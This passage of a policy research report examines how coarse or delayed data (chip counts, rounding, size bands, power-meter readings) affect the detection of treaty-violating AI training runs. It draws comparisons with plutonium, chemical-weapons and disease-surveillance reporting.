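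At that rate, monthly data with a 10-day embargo would stop guaranteeing a timely warning after about ten weeks, when the run had shrunk to 64 days. In less than six months, the data would always arrive too late. Training times would probably fall more slowly than this, because it is hard to spread one run efficiently over ever more chips, and developers have tended to use extra computing capacity to train bigger models rather than to finish sooner. The first model at a dangerous level might therefore still take months to train, and a release schedule based on today's frontier runs might catch it. It would be much less likely to catch a state that trained a model at the same level a year later. Negotiators would need to revise a fixed-length embargo frequently, or they could tie its length to the shortest time in which a state's largest site could reach the threshold.

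Companies may want longer embargoes than the timing condition allows. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A company that wants to keep its lead secret for as long as it lasts might therefore ask for an embargo of several months. But for a 100-day run and monthly data, the longest embargo that still guarantees a timely warning is 46 days.

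## How coarse can figures be before a violation disappears in them?

Figures that arrive in time may still be too coarse to show a violation. Since the late 1990s, governments have accepted very coarse declarations of civil plutonium and industrial chemicals, mainly because inspectors have other ways to find cheating.

### Plutonium in steps of 100 kilograms

Late in 1997, nine governments, including the United States, Russia, China and Japan, promised to publish their civil plutonium holdings every year. Their guidelines appear in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* (1998), better known as INFCIRC/549. Each country reports its stock as of 31 December, broken down by location, such as stores at reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Countries round the figures to the nearest 100 kilograms.

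The IAEA calls 8 kilograms of plutonium, which might be enough for one bomb, a significant quantity. One rounding step of 100 kilograms could therefore be enough for about twelve weapons. If a state removed 8 kilograms, the published figure would have only an 8 per cent chance of changing. For plutonium still inside used fuel, which takes longer to turn into a weapon, the step is 1,000 kilograms.

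A visible change in the figures may also be only a correction to the data. The American declaration for the end of 1997, printed in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* (1999), shows the plutonium in used fuel away from reactor sites rising from 13 to 15 tonnes in a year. The 2-tonne increase equals 250 significant quantities, but according to a footnote, all of it was a correction. The United States sent the declaration in September 1999, more than twenty months after the date it describes.

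Missing countries leave a bigger gap in the figures than the rounding does. A review by the Institute for Science and International Security noted that India, Italy, Spain, Sweden and the Netherlands had separated plutonium but did not take part.

The guidelines do not explain the choice of 100 kilograms. They say the figures are published for transparency and public understanding, and a separate system is used to detect missing plutonium. Plants keep a running account of the plutonium in each area of the site. IAEA inspectors compare these accounts with what they find, measure samples, and use seals and cameras to check that nobody has moved material between visits. Five of the nine states have nuclear weapons, and inspections there are voluntary, but a government with an arsenal has little reason to divert 8 kilograms from its own power industry.

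Even exact accounts can miss losses. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman 2005) revisits a 1990 calculation for Rokkasho, a large Japanese reprocessing plant. With measurements accurate to 1 per cent and one stocktaking a year, a loss would have to reach 246 kilograms before the accounts alone could reveal it with 95 per cent confidence. At a Japanese plant that made plutonium fuel, about 69 kilograms were missing from the accounts by 1994 because plutonium powder had built up inside the equipment. After the gap became public, the operator took more than two years and spent $100 million to bring it below 10 kilograms.

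AI chips should be easier to account for than plutonium powders and solutions, which inspectors have to weigh and sample. The IAEA expects some mismatch at plants that handle these materials, but none where the material comes in countable items. Chips are countable and many have serial numbers, so inspectors could check a register of declared chips almost exactly. The large errors arise in estimating how many chips a country has not declared.

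### Chemical production in ranges

Some chemicals that can serve as weapons also have lawful uses. Phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War, is now used to make plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires a site that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of phosgene or another chemical in the same class to declare its output, but only as one of five ranges. The lowest is 30 to 200 tonnes, the next 200 to 1,000, and the highest anything above 100,000. For most other organic chemicals, which are less worrying, the Convention has just three ranges, starting with everything under 1,000 tonnes.

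A plant could raise its output almost tenfold and stay in the same range. Governments can accept this because the inspectors are mainly looking for nerve agents and other chemicals from the most dangerous class, which an ordinary plant should not have. A sample can reveal them whatever the plant's total output.

The ranges mostly help the secretariat decide where to inspect. Routine inspections cover only sites that make more than 200 tonnes of a chemical in phosgene's class, which is also the amount at which the second range begins. The secretariat picks among these sites at random. A country with 100 declared sites receives at most eight such inspections a year, and no country receives more than 20. The host gets five days' notice.

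Under the chemical treaty, other member states may ask for a list of the sites with their names, addresses and chemicals, but the list leaves out the ranges. The EU does the reverse with data centres, publishing size bands without addresses. The treaty's approach would suit an AI company whose buildings are well known but whose capacity is not.

The secretariat can also check declarations against each other. Countries report how much of each chemical they bought from and sold to every other country, so one side's exports should match the other's imports. The *Declarations Handbook* (2013) from the OPCW, the organisation that runs the treaty, has an annex on resolving mismatches. The same comparison would work for AI chips, which come from only a few manufacturers.

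Neither precedent fits AI closely, though. An inspector can find a nerve agent in a sample, but a forbidden training run uses the same chips as a permitted one, and its only violation may be using too many of them for too long. Quantities therefore matter much more for AI, so coarse figures hide more of what an inspector needs to know.

### How many chips a forbidden run needs

Compute thresholds are usually set in FLOP, but a register counts chips, so verifiers must convert between the two. At 40 per cent of its peak speed, an H100 delivers about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, or 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP over 100 days. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore needs about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 290. A state that trains for 200 days instead needs half as many chips.

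Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in four treaty proposals, including the MIRI draft. The other three, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table adds the number of H100s that would reach each limit in 100 days.

| Proposal | Ban above | H100s for 100 days | Licence or monitoring above | H100s for 100 days |
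|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 10²² FLOP | 3 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 |

The chips for the strictest ban would fit in three shipping containers, while those for the loosest would draw about 290 megawatts.

Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre also propose banning computing speeds above 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s at peak speed. The lower speed limit is much stricter than the FLOP limit in the same proposal, because 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. It is also easier to check, since an inspector can count chips without knowing what they have been used for.

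### The chance of noticing hidden chips

Suppose a country declares 1,000,000 H100-equivalents and secretly has 10,000 more. The secretariat makes its own estimate from chip sales and customs records, and raises an alarm if that estimate is far enough above the declaration. The chance that it notices the hidden chips is

Φ(v/σ − z).

Here v is the size of the violation, 10,000 chips. The standard deviation of the secretariat's errors is σ, so about two thirds of its estimates would fall within σ of the truth. The alarm goes off when the gap reaches z standard deviations, and z is 1.645 for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Φ turns the result into a probability by giving the share of a bell curve that lies below it, so Φ(0) is 50 per cent. The formula assumes that the errors follow a bell curve and average zero.

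If the secretariat knows the total to within 5 per cent, σ is 50,000 chips, and the alarm goes off when the secretariat's estimate is about 82,000 above the declaration. With 10,000 hidden chips, v/σ is 0.2 and the chance of an alarm is Φ(−1.445), or about 7 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for an honest country. With 100,000 hidden chips, the chance rises to about 64 per cent.

For a 95 per cent chance of an alarm, v has to be 3.29 times σ, or about 165,000 chips. As Lyman explains, the IAEA once used the same multiple to judge how much missing plutonium accounting could detect, and the figure of 246 kilograms for Rokkasho was calculated with it.

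An error of 5 per cent is realistic. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracing the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners would leave about a million, or 5 per cent, unaccounted for. The error could be larger for a country that buys smuggled chips.

More precise estimates make violations much easier to detect. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, a guide to nuclear accounting, shows how the same loss stands out more clearly when the measurements vary less. If the secretariat knew the country's total to within 1 per cent, it would almost certainly notice 100,000 hidden chips, but it would notice 10,000 only 26 per cent of the time.

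The secretariat could also detect more violations by accepting more false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent and the original 5 per cent error, it would detect 10,000 hidden chips 26 per cent of the time and 100,000 about 88 per cent of the time. But if it tested 30 honest countries every quarter, it would raise an average of 24 false alarms a year, compared with six at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

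Lyman argues that nuclear inspectors should tolerate more false alarms, as airport security does, because missing a real theft could be so much worse. But wrongly accusing a government could drive it out of the treaty, which is more serious than delaying a passenger for a few minutes. His argument would apply better to AI monitoring if an alarm led first to a private question to the government.

### Site figures and shared errors

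Site-level figures can reveal much smaller violations. Suppose the declared million chips are spread evenly over 100 sites, and the secretariat knows each site's count of 10,000 to within 5 per cent, or 500 chips. If the state puts all 10,000 extra chips at one site, the count there doubles and the secretariat is practically certain to notice.

Testing 100 sites produces more false alarms, about five per round if each test has a 5 per cent chance of one. The secretariat can bring the chance of any false alarm in the country back to 5 per cent by raising z to 3.28. It would still have a 95 per cent chance of detecting 2,500 extra chips at one site. If it had only the country total, the state would have to hide about 165,000 chips before the secretariat had the same chance of detecting them.

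A careful government would put 100 extra chips in each building instead. No single site would look suspicious, and the secretariat would have to add up its estimates for all 100 sites. Whether it could detect the extra chips in the total depends on what caused the errors in the estimates.

Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017), in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*, insist on estimating random and systematic errors separately, because the two add up differently. A random error, such as a misread photograph, affects only one site, so overestimates at some sites partly cancel underestimates at others. If the standard deviation (σ) is 500 for one site, it is only 5,000 for the total over 100 sites.

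A systematic error affects every site in the same direction. If the secretariat works out chip numbers from power consumption and assumes the wrong power draw per chip, all 100 estimates will be too high or all too low. The errors don't cancel when the estimates are added, so σ grows a hundredfold, to 50,000.

| Errors in the site estimates | σ for the country | Chance of noticing 10,000 chips spread over 100 sites |
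|---|---|---|
| All independent | 5,000 | 64% |
| 2% shared, the rest independent | 20,500 | 12% |
| All shared | 50,000 | 7% |

In all three rows, the secretariat's estimate for each site is accurate to within 5 per cent. Even a small error shared by all the sites accounts for most of the overall error, and adding sites would not reduce it. Inspectors could reduce it by counting the chips at a few sites and correcting the faulty assumption behind it. The secretariat could also compare each site's estimate with earlier ones for the same site. If the estimate is always 3 per cent too high, the change from one quarter to the next will still be nearly right.

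Site figures cover only sites the secretariat knows about. If the 10,000 extra chips are in a secret building, they appear in none of the 100 estimates, although a national estimate based on chip sales might include them. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory onwards to searching for secret data centres. The supply chain is narrow enough to watch, and secret data centres may be hard to find.

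### What rounding hides

Suppose the secretariat has an exact count but publishes it rounded to the nearest 50,000. If a country adds 10,000 chips, the published total changes only if the count crosses a rounding boundary, so the addition stays hidden four times in five. When the total does change, it rises by 50,000, five times the real increase. In general, a change of v stays hidden with probability 1 − v/w, where w is the rounding step and v is smaller than w.

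A government knows its own count, so it can work out how many chips it could add without changing the published figure. It could add 24,999 if it started from exactly 1,000,000, or almost 50,000 if it started from 975,000. The larger addition is enough for 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

Rounding hinders other states more when their own information is better. Suppose a rival government compares the rounded declaration with an estimate from its intelligence agencies. If the estimate is accurate to 5 per cent, rounding lowers the chance of noticing 100,000 hidden chips only from 64 to 61 per cent. If it is accurate to 0.5 per cent, rounding lowers the chance of noticing 10,000 hidden chips from 64 to about 22 per cent. States could therefore agree to coarse rounding while outside estimates are poor, but they would need to adopt finer rounding as the estimates improved.

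### Bands and their edges

A size band hides every change that doesn't cross one of its edges. A site reported as having between 2,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents could grow almost fivefold unnoticed. That would hardly matter under a ban on runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, because such a run needs 290,000 chips for 100 days. But if the ban started at 10²⁴ FLOP, the added chips could be enough for 27 forbidden runs at once.

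A threshold that triggers a duty also gives operators a reason to stay just below it. A chemical plant that makes 190 tonnes a year avoids the routine inspections that begin at 200, although other states can still request a special one. If an AI treaty required reports only from sites with at least 10,000 chips, a state could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at three sites with 9,700 chips each. With about 5,000 chips per site, it would need six sites to finish in the same time. Scher and Thiergart warn that even sites this small could train a model together, and think a state breaking a ban might well use them this way.

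Lowering the reporting threshold makes it harder to split a run across unreported sites. If reporting began at 290 chips, a state would need at least 100 unreported sites for the same run, and each would need staff, electricity and a cover story. But the secretariat would have far more reports to process. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Adding up all the sites that belong to one owner would cost less, as would inspecting a few of the smaller sites at random.

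A developer could also exploit a FLOP limit by stopping a run just below it, at 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP in the case of the MIRI draft, and then improving the model in what it called a separate job. The draft limits later training to 10²³ FLOP, so the total would exceed the main limit by no more than about 10 per cent, provided inspectors counted all the later jobs together.

### What other states can see for themselves

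Coarse figures do less harm when other states can find the sites on their own. Koopmanschap and Barten estimated in July 2026 that finding sites this way mostly works down to about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents.

Larger sites are easier to identify by their cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt facility fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large chillers or a row of cooling towers. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and needs only ordinary air conditioning.

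The evidence for the exact limit is thin and comes mainly from Joshua Clymer's 2025 test of one program for recognising data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The largest of those four was 3.2 megawatts, so the test didn't cover sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, and the true limit could be well below 10. Intelligence agencies may also be able to find smaller sites than open researchers can.

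But the estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. A government could put the chips in a factory that already has large cooling towers and a heavy electricity supply. Koopmanschap and Barten say that facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out if a state actively conceals them, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

A site with 10,000 H100s needs only a month for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but most of a year for 10²⁶. A site too small for satellites to recognise could therefore break either limit. Satellites are a useful backstop for a limit of 10²⁷ and some help with 10²⁶. The amount of computing power a site can have without being recognised will also rise as chips become more efficient, because a 10-megawatt building will hold more of it.

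### Which limits country totals could police

The larger a country's declared total, the more chips it can hide in the error. The table gives the largest total at which the secretariat would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting chips hidden for a 100-day run, with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

| Limit on training runs | Hidden H100s needed | Largest country total, if known to within 5% | Largest country total, if known to within 1% |
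|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 1,800 | 8,800 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 18,000 | 88,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 180,000 | 880,000 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 1.8 million | 8.8 million |

Country totals could thus expose violations of a 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP limit only in countries with few AI chips. They could work in middle-sized countries for a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures attribute about 1.1 million chips to China. If each had the computing power of one H100, a total accurate to 1 per cent would reveal the hidden chips for a 10²⁶ FLOP run about 84 per cent of the time. But an estimate that accurate is unlikely while nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought in.

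The United States probably has more than 10 million H100-equivalents, since American companies own most of the world's capacity. With 10 million, a total accurate to 5 per cent would reveal the chips for even a 10²⁷ run only one time in seven, while a total accurate to 1 per cent would reveal them about nine times in ten. For the two countries that matter most, totals could plausibly reveal violations of only the loosest published limit, and in the American case only if the data were very good.

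All of these figures assume that the violator uses undeclared chips. A state with a million declared chips could assign 3 per cent of them to a forbidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and its chip total would still be correct. Reporting total chip-hours used would hardly help either. If the chips would otherwise have stood idle, the run would add 0.8 per cent to the annual total, and a secretariat that knew that total to within 5 per cent would detect it about 7 per cent of the time. If they would otherwise have done lawful work, the total would not change. The secretariat needs readings from inside the sites to find out what declared chips are being used for.

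## How finely must power use be measured to recognise training?

A meter on a data centre's supply line could measure power use without touching the chips or relying on the operator's software. Its readings can distinguish training from other work only if they are frequent enough to show a pattern that repeats about once a second.

### The rhythm of training

In a large training run, thousands of chips each work on their own share of the data. At the end of every step they exchange results, and none can continue until the slowest has finished. Computing takes much more power than exchanging results, so the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls with each step, as Choukse, Warrier and colleagues explain in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*.

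Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modelled this pattern using published measurements. In their model, a step takes about a second, computing takes up 55 to 80 per cent of that time, and power falls by about 30 per cent during the exchange. According to *EasyRider* (2026), the fall may be much larger in large clusters of modern chips, at 80 to 95 per cent of their load in a fraction of a second.

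Serving, in which a finished model answers users' requests, has no lasting rhythm of this kind. Requests arrive at random, and the set of requests the chips are processing changes from step to step. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) likewise reports that serving does not produce similar electrical patterns.

### A test on simulated data centres

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested how good a meter has to be to detect the rhythm of training. They had no readings from a real facility, so they simulated the power draw with Ko and Zhu's model of training and their own model of serving. One large job, either training or serving, accounted for 90 per cent of the AI computing equipment's peak power. Small background training jobs accounted for the rest, so the detector had to find a large training run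 among small ones. Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 five-minute recordings with a large training job and 200 with a large serving job, and set the detector to give a false alarm on 1 per cent of the serving recordings.

The rhythm of a real training run varies, because overheated chips and congested networks slow the run down for seconds or hours. A test that looked for a fixed rhythm caught 98 per cent of steady runs, but only 59 per cent once the rhythm typically drifted by a tenth of a beat per second. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method used in sonar and in searches for gravitational waves. It cuts the recording into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures the strength of each frequency in each piece, and looks for a strong frequency that changes only slowly between pieces. With 20 readings a second, this method caught at least 96 per cent of training runs, even at the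 largest drift they tried.

They then made the meter worse.

| Readings per second | Each reading averages over | Training runs detected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | An instant | Nearly all |
| 2 | An instant | Nearly all |
| 20 | Half a second | 94% |
| 20 | One second | 32% |
| 1 | An instant | 33% |
| 0.5 | An instant | No better than chance |

A meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages over no more than half a second is therefore good enough. A meter that filters out fast changes before it samples would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the full range of rhythms in the study. Both are far slower than laboratory equipment, and operators could fit either one to an existing building.

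### Why averaging erases the rhythm

Suppose a training run repeats a one-second cycle, drawing 100 megawatts for 0.6 seconds while its chips compute, then 70 megawatts for 0.4 seconds while they exchange results. A one-second average always covers one full cycle, so it is 88 megawatts wherever it starts, and the meter shows a flat line. Half-second averages still vary between 76 and 100 megawatts, so the cycle is easy to see.

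For a smooth swing that repeats f times a second, averaging over τ seconds leaves this fraction of its size:

|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

If a training run's power use rises and falls once a second, averaging over a tenth of a second preserves 98 per cent of the swing, averaging over half a second preserves 64 per cent, and averaging over a full second removes it entirely. A run that cycles once every two seconds would still keep 64 per cent of its swing after one-second averaging, which is why the one-second meter in the study detected some runs.

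Taking too few readings does similar damage even if each reading is exact. A meter needs more than two readings per beat to show a rhythm at its true speed. With one reading a second, a training run at 0.9 beats a second appears to repeat every ten seconds, much as a fast wheel can seem to turn slowly on film, and the detector does not check for rhythms that slow.

Some training runs have slower rhythms. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measured power swings that repeat from once a second to once every few tens of seconds. Averaging power over one second would preserve 98 per cent of the size of a swing that repeats every ten seconds, so a slower meter could be enough to find such a run if the detector searched lower frequencies and used longer stretches of the recording. It is therefore safest to treat two readings a second as a minimum for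 fast runs, and some large runs may be easier to detect than assumed in the study.

### What hourly data can still show

Electricity data averaged over 15 minutes are far too coarse to show any of these rhythms. The averaging shrinks a once-a-second swing by a factor of at least 2,800, so a 30-megawatt swing would leave a trace of roughly 10 kilowatts. A swing that repeats every 20 seconds would shrink to less than 1 per cent of its size. Releasing the figures faster, even within a minute, would not help identify training by its rhythm, because the averaging removes the signal before release.

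Coarse data show how large and how steady a load is. Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, note that at hourly resolution training looks like a large industrial plant that runs at nearly constant power for days or months. Serving varies with user demand, with daily and weekly peaks. A 100-megawatt site whose consumption never dips at night would therefore be a reasonable place to send inspectors. The steady load would not prove that the site was training, since a company could queue up serving work to fill the quiet hours.

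Total energy is also a weak guide to the amount of computing done. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham found that the energy an Nvidia A100 chip needs for one operation can vary about 25-fold with the type of arithmetic and the data. They produced pairs of runs that used equal energy, although one run did extra, undeclared work equivalent to up to 41 per cent of the chip's capacity. The maximum that could stay hidden fell to about 6 per cent under several further assumptions, including that inspectors could rerun the declared work and observe the chip's clock speed. No method for observing the clock is ready to use. Monitors' FLOP estimates from energy use are therefore much more useful for checking operators who are honest than for detecting deception.

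Data at one reading a second fall between these cases. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) uses the kind of readings that grid operators already collect from substations. When one training job spans several sites, their loads can rise and fall together for 10 to 30 seconds. A statistical test can detect this shared movement and identify the substations involved. This could help expose a run split between sites, which a country total or a single site's figures would miss. So far the evidence comes from a simulated grid with three AI data centres.

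### How evidence builds up

A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per window, an honest site would set off about three false alarms a day, and a thousand honest sites about 3,000. The secretariat would have to combine results from many windows before it accused anyone.

Kimpson and colleagues keep a running score across windows. For each window, they calculate p, the share of training-free recordings that look at least as much like training as that window does, and multiply the score by 1/(2√p). A p of 1 per cent multiplies the score by five, while a p of 50 per cent, typical of a training-free window, reduces it by about 30 per cent. The alarm goes off when the score passes 1,000. Five windows in a row at 1 per cent, lasting 25 minutes in total, would trigger the alarm.

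The rule keeps the chance of ever flagging an honest site to about 0.1 per cent, however long the meter runs, so a thousand honest sites would produce about one false alarm in total. These figures hold only if errors in different windows are independent, but a real building might have a quirk that causes errors for weeks. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the rule raised three false alarms.

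Operators can make runs harder to detect by disguising them, but this takes extra computing. Even with the most effective disguise in the study, the share of runs caught rose from 44 per cent after an hour to 75 per cent after six hours and 87 per cent after a day.

If a run stood out after one day instead of the ten in the earlier calculation, verdicts came daily, and states still had 14 days to respond, the worst case would be 1 + 1 + 14 = 16 days. That is soon enough to stop a run as short as Microsoft's 21-day one.

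### Measuring closer to the chips

Instruments on individual chips pick up more detail than a meter for the whole building. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and took 10 million readings a second. From five-second recordings, their program distinguished training, serving and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on AI models it had not seen. Cutting the sampling rate 256-fold made little difference to the accuracy.

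*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reached 98.2 per cent with only one reading a second, the rate at which the building meter failed. It used nine kinds of reading from each chip, including memory use and temperature, so it didn't depend on the rhythm of a single power figure. But the operator's own software reports these readings, so the method would need chips that stop the operator from altering them.

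In the most recent experiment, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) built a monitor without using examples of forbidden work. He recorded an H200's current while the chip served users or sat idle, and the monitor raised an alarm whenever the current looked different. It caught all 188 bursts of hidden training in the test, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour, so the secretariat would again have to combine readings before acting on them.

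The monitor also depends heavily on the recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings used to teach the monitor what was normal, but included it in those used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed all 188 bursts without any sign of a fault. Inspectors could discover this particular mistake by running a known training job and checking whether the alarm went off.

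### Simulations and false rhythms

The chip-level studies measured real hardware, but the result for a whole building comes from simulation. Ko and Zhu based their training model on published measurements and could not test it in detail against a large facility. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, say that the largest operators treat their load data as business secrets and rarely disclose them. Measurements on one chip are a poor substitute because a single chip has no others to exchange results with, and on the A100 that Kimpson and colleagues tested, the rhythm was only about 0.4 per cent of the power draw.

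Their model of serving is less certain still, since they devised it and have not compared it with measurements. If real serving is more regular than they assume, the false-alarm rate will be higher than 1 per cent. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), an open dataset with ten power readings a second from 405 serving runs, could be used for a first check. Before relying on the detector at a real site, the secretariat would also need to record the site's power when no large training run was under way, and use those recordings to set the alarm threshold.

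Some other loads have a rhythm like that of training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five, including a non-AI program that repeats a cycle, user requests that arrive in regular waves, and a control circuit that makes the hardware's power draw oscillate. Their classifiers mistook each one for training at least 97 per cent of the time. A more sensitive meter wouldn't solve this when the power patterns are the same. The secretariat could keep a list of known rhythms for each building, but it would still have to treat an alarm as grounds for questions or a visit.

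The secretariat also cannot tell from the rhythm alone whether a run breaks a compute threshold. A site may have permission for small training runs, which can set off the same detector. To judge a run's size, the secretariat would have to combine how long the rhythm lasts with the site's energy use and chip count, and each of these measurements has its own errors.

Fine readings are also the ones operators have most reason to protect. They show how long each training step takes, and Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work that recovered the design of AI models from physical measurements of chips. But the detector needs at least 600 readings from each five-minute window to produce a single score, so a secured computer at the site could analyse the readings there and release only the verdict. This would be in line with the confidential analysis of sensor data that Baker and colleagues propose.

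## What happened in other fields when warning data were made coarser or later?

The detection rates in the last few sections come from calculation, simulation and small experiments. Health agencies, central banks and bond regulators have worked with coarse or late data for decades, and researchers have measured some of the effects.

### Patients moved on the map

Health agencies search for outbreaks by looking for clusters, places where unusually many people fall ill at about the same time. A common method, the scan statistic, slides circles of many sizes over a map and compares the cases inside each circle with the number expected there. This requires knowing where patients live, but an address can identify a patient, so many agencies record each patient at the centre of their postal district.

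In *Privacy protection versus cluster detection in spatial epidemiology*, Olson, Grannis and Mandl (2006) measured how replacing patients' exact addresses with postal districts affects outbreak detection. They took three years of visits to a children's hospital for respiratory illness and added artificial outbreaks of ten patients living close together. With exact addresses, a scan for clusters found one in 73 per cent of 17,600 tests. With postal districts, it found one in 45 per cent, according to a short version of the study. The clusters found using postal districts contained an average of ten unrelated patients, compared with four using exact addresses.

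The loss was worst when an outbreak crossed a district boundary. If each case is mapped to the centre of its district, two neighbours on opposite sides of a street can appear kilometres apart. Country totals could similarly make it harder to detect a training run split between data centres in two countries, since each total would include only half of the extra chips.

Ozonoff, Jeffery and colleagues (2007), in *Effect of spatial resolution on cluster detection*, tested a scan for disease clusters at 12 levels of coarseness on 3,000 simulated maps, each with 90 scattered patients and an outbreak of 10. The scan located nearly all the outbreaks from exact positions and about 40 per cent from the coarsest grid. False detections rose from 2 per cent with exact positions to nearly 20 per cent with the finest grid, then increased only slowly as the squares grew. For an agency that already merges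 some locations, the main effect of merging more is therefore to miss more outbreaks.

A later study, *Influence of Spatial Resolution on Space-Time Disease Cluster Detection* (Jones and Kulldorff, 2012), found almost no loss. It placed 10,000 artificial outbreaks among real insurance records of lung infections in Tennessee. Merging addresses into postal districts lowered the chance of detecting a cluster by about 1.4 per cent on average, and merging them into counties lowered it by 2 per cent. But many of these outbreaks were faint. Even with exact addresses, the scan never detected more than 26 per cent of the small ones, so merging had less room to lower detection than in the earlier simulations, where the outbreaks were intense.

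Merging the data made the Tennessee outbreaks harder to locate. The share of patients in a detected cluster who belonged to the outbreak fell by 26 per cent when data were merged by postal district and by 37 per cent when they were merged by county. Jones and Kulldorff conclude that health workers using merged data would probably still notice an outbreak but have more trouble isolating it. The equivalent under an AI treaty would be knowing that a region had too many chips but not which building to inspect.

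Random displacement did much less damage than merging. Cassa, Grannis and colleagues (2006) moved each patient's location a random distance in *A context-sensitive approach to anonymizing spatial surveillance data*. The moves were shorter in crowded areas, where a small move is enough to hide someone among many neighbours. In 12,600 simulated weeks, an average move of 0.25 kilometres lowered the scan's sensitivity by less than 4 per cent. If the agency draws a new random move for each release, anyone can undo the blurring by averaging many releases, as with random rounding. The method's inventors later studied such attacks in *Re-identification of home addresses from spatial locations anonymized by Gaussian skew*.

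Shifting mapped locations would do little to hide AI facilities. If a patient's location is shifted by a few hundred metres, the patient could live in any of hundreds of homes, but a 100-megawatt data centre may be the only one in its province. A shift of 0.25 kilometres would not hide it, and neither would 250 kilometres if satellites could see it.

### Weeks lost to merged locations

Coarse locations can also delay detection. Higgs, Mohtashemi and colleagues (2007), in *Early Detection of Tuberculosis Outbreaks among the San Francisco Homeless*, re-examined 392 tuberculosis cases from 1991 to 2002. Laboratory tests had already shown which patients carried the same strain, so the researchers knew when the real outbreaks happened. They ran the scan as if the data were arriving month by month, once with exact addresses and once with each patient placed at the centre of their census tract,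 a small district used in population counts.

The scan found all four outbreaks with exact addresses but only three with census tracts. The 1997 outbreak appeared four weeks later in the census-tract data, and the period the scan needed to identify it ended eight weeks later. Four outbreaks are too few to give a reliable detection rate, but the delay makes sense because a signal spread over a larger area needs more cases before it stands out. In the timing condition for stopping a training run, coarse data would likewise increase d, the days of activity needed before the run is noticeable, even if the secretariat received the data immediately.

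### Daily, weekly and monthly reports

Analysing data more often does not always reveal more outbreaks. *Syndromic Surveillance for Local Outbreaks of Lower-Respiratory Infections* compared daily and weekly scans of the same records for 1999 and 2006. The daily scans produced 194 alarms, which staff would have had to investigate, but these belonged to only 10 separate clusters. The weekly scans produced 75 alarms belonging to 12 clusters. Brilleaud, Durand and colleagues (2022), in *Joint assessment of temporal segmentation, time unit and detection algorithms*, analysed 19,200 simulated series and found that no single reporting period was best for every illness and detection method.

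Weekly totals are enough for some purposes. In *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (2026), a method for estimating how fast influenza spreads gave almost the same results from weekly hospital totals as from daily ones. An epidemic that builds over months shows a clear trend in both. *Prospective Spatiotemporal Cluster Detection Using SaTScan*, which advises health agencies, explains that daily data are more useful for sudden local outbreaks, partly because these do not follow the calendar week.

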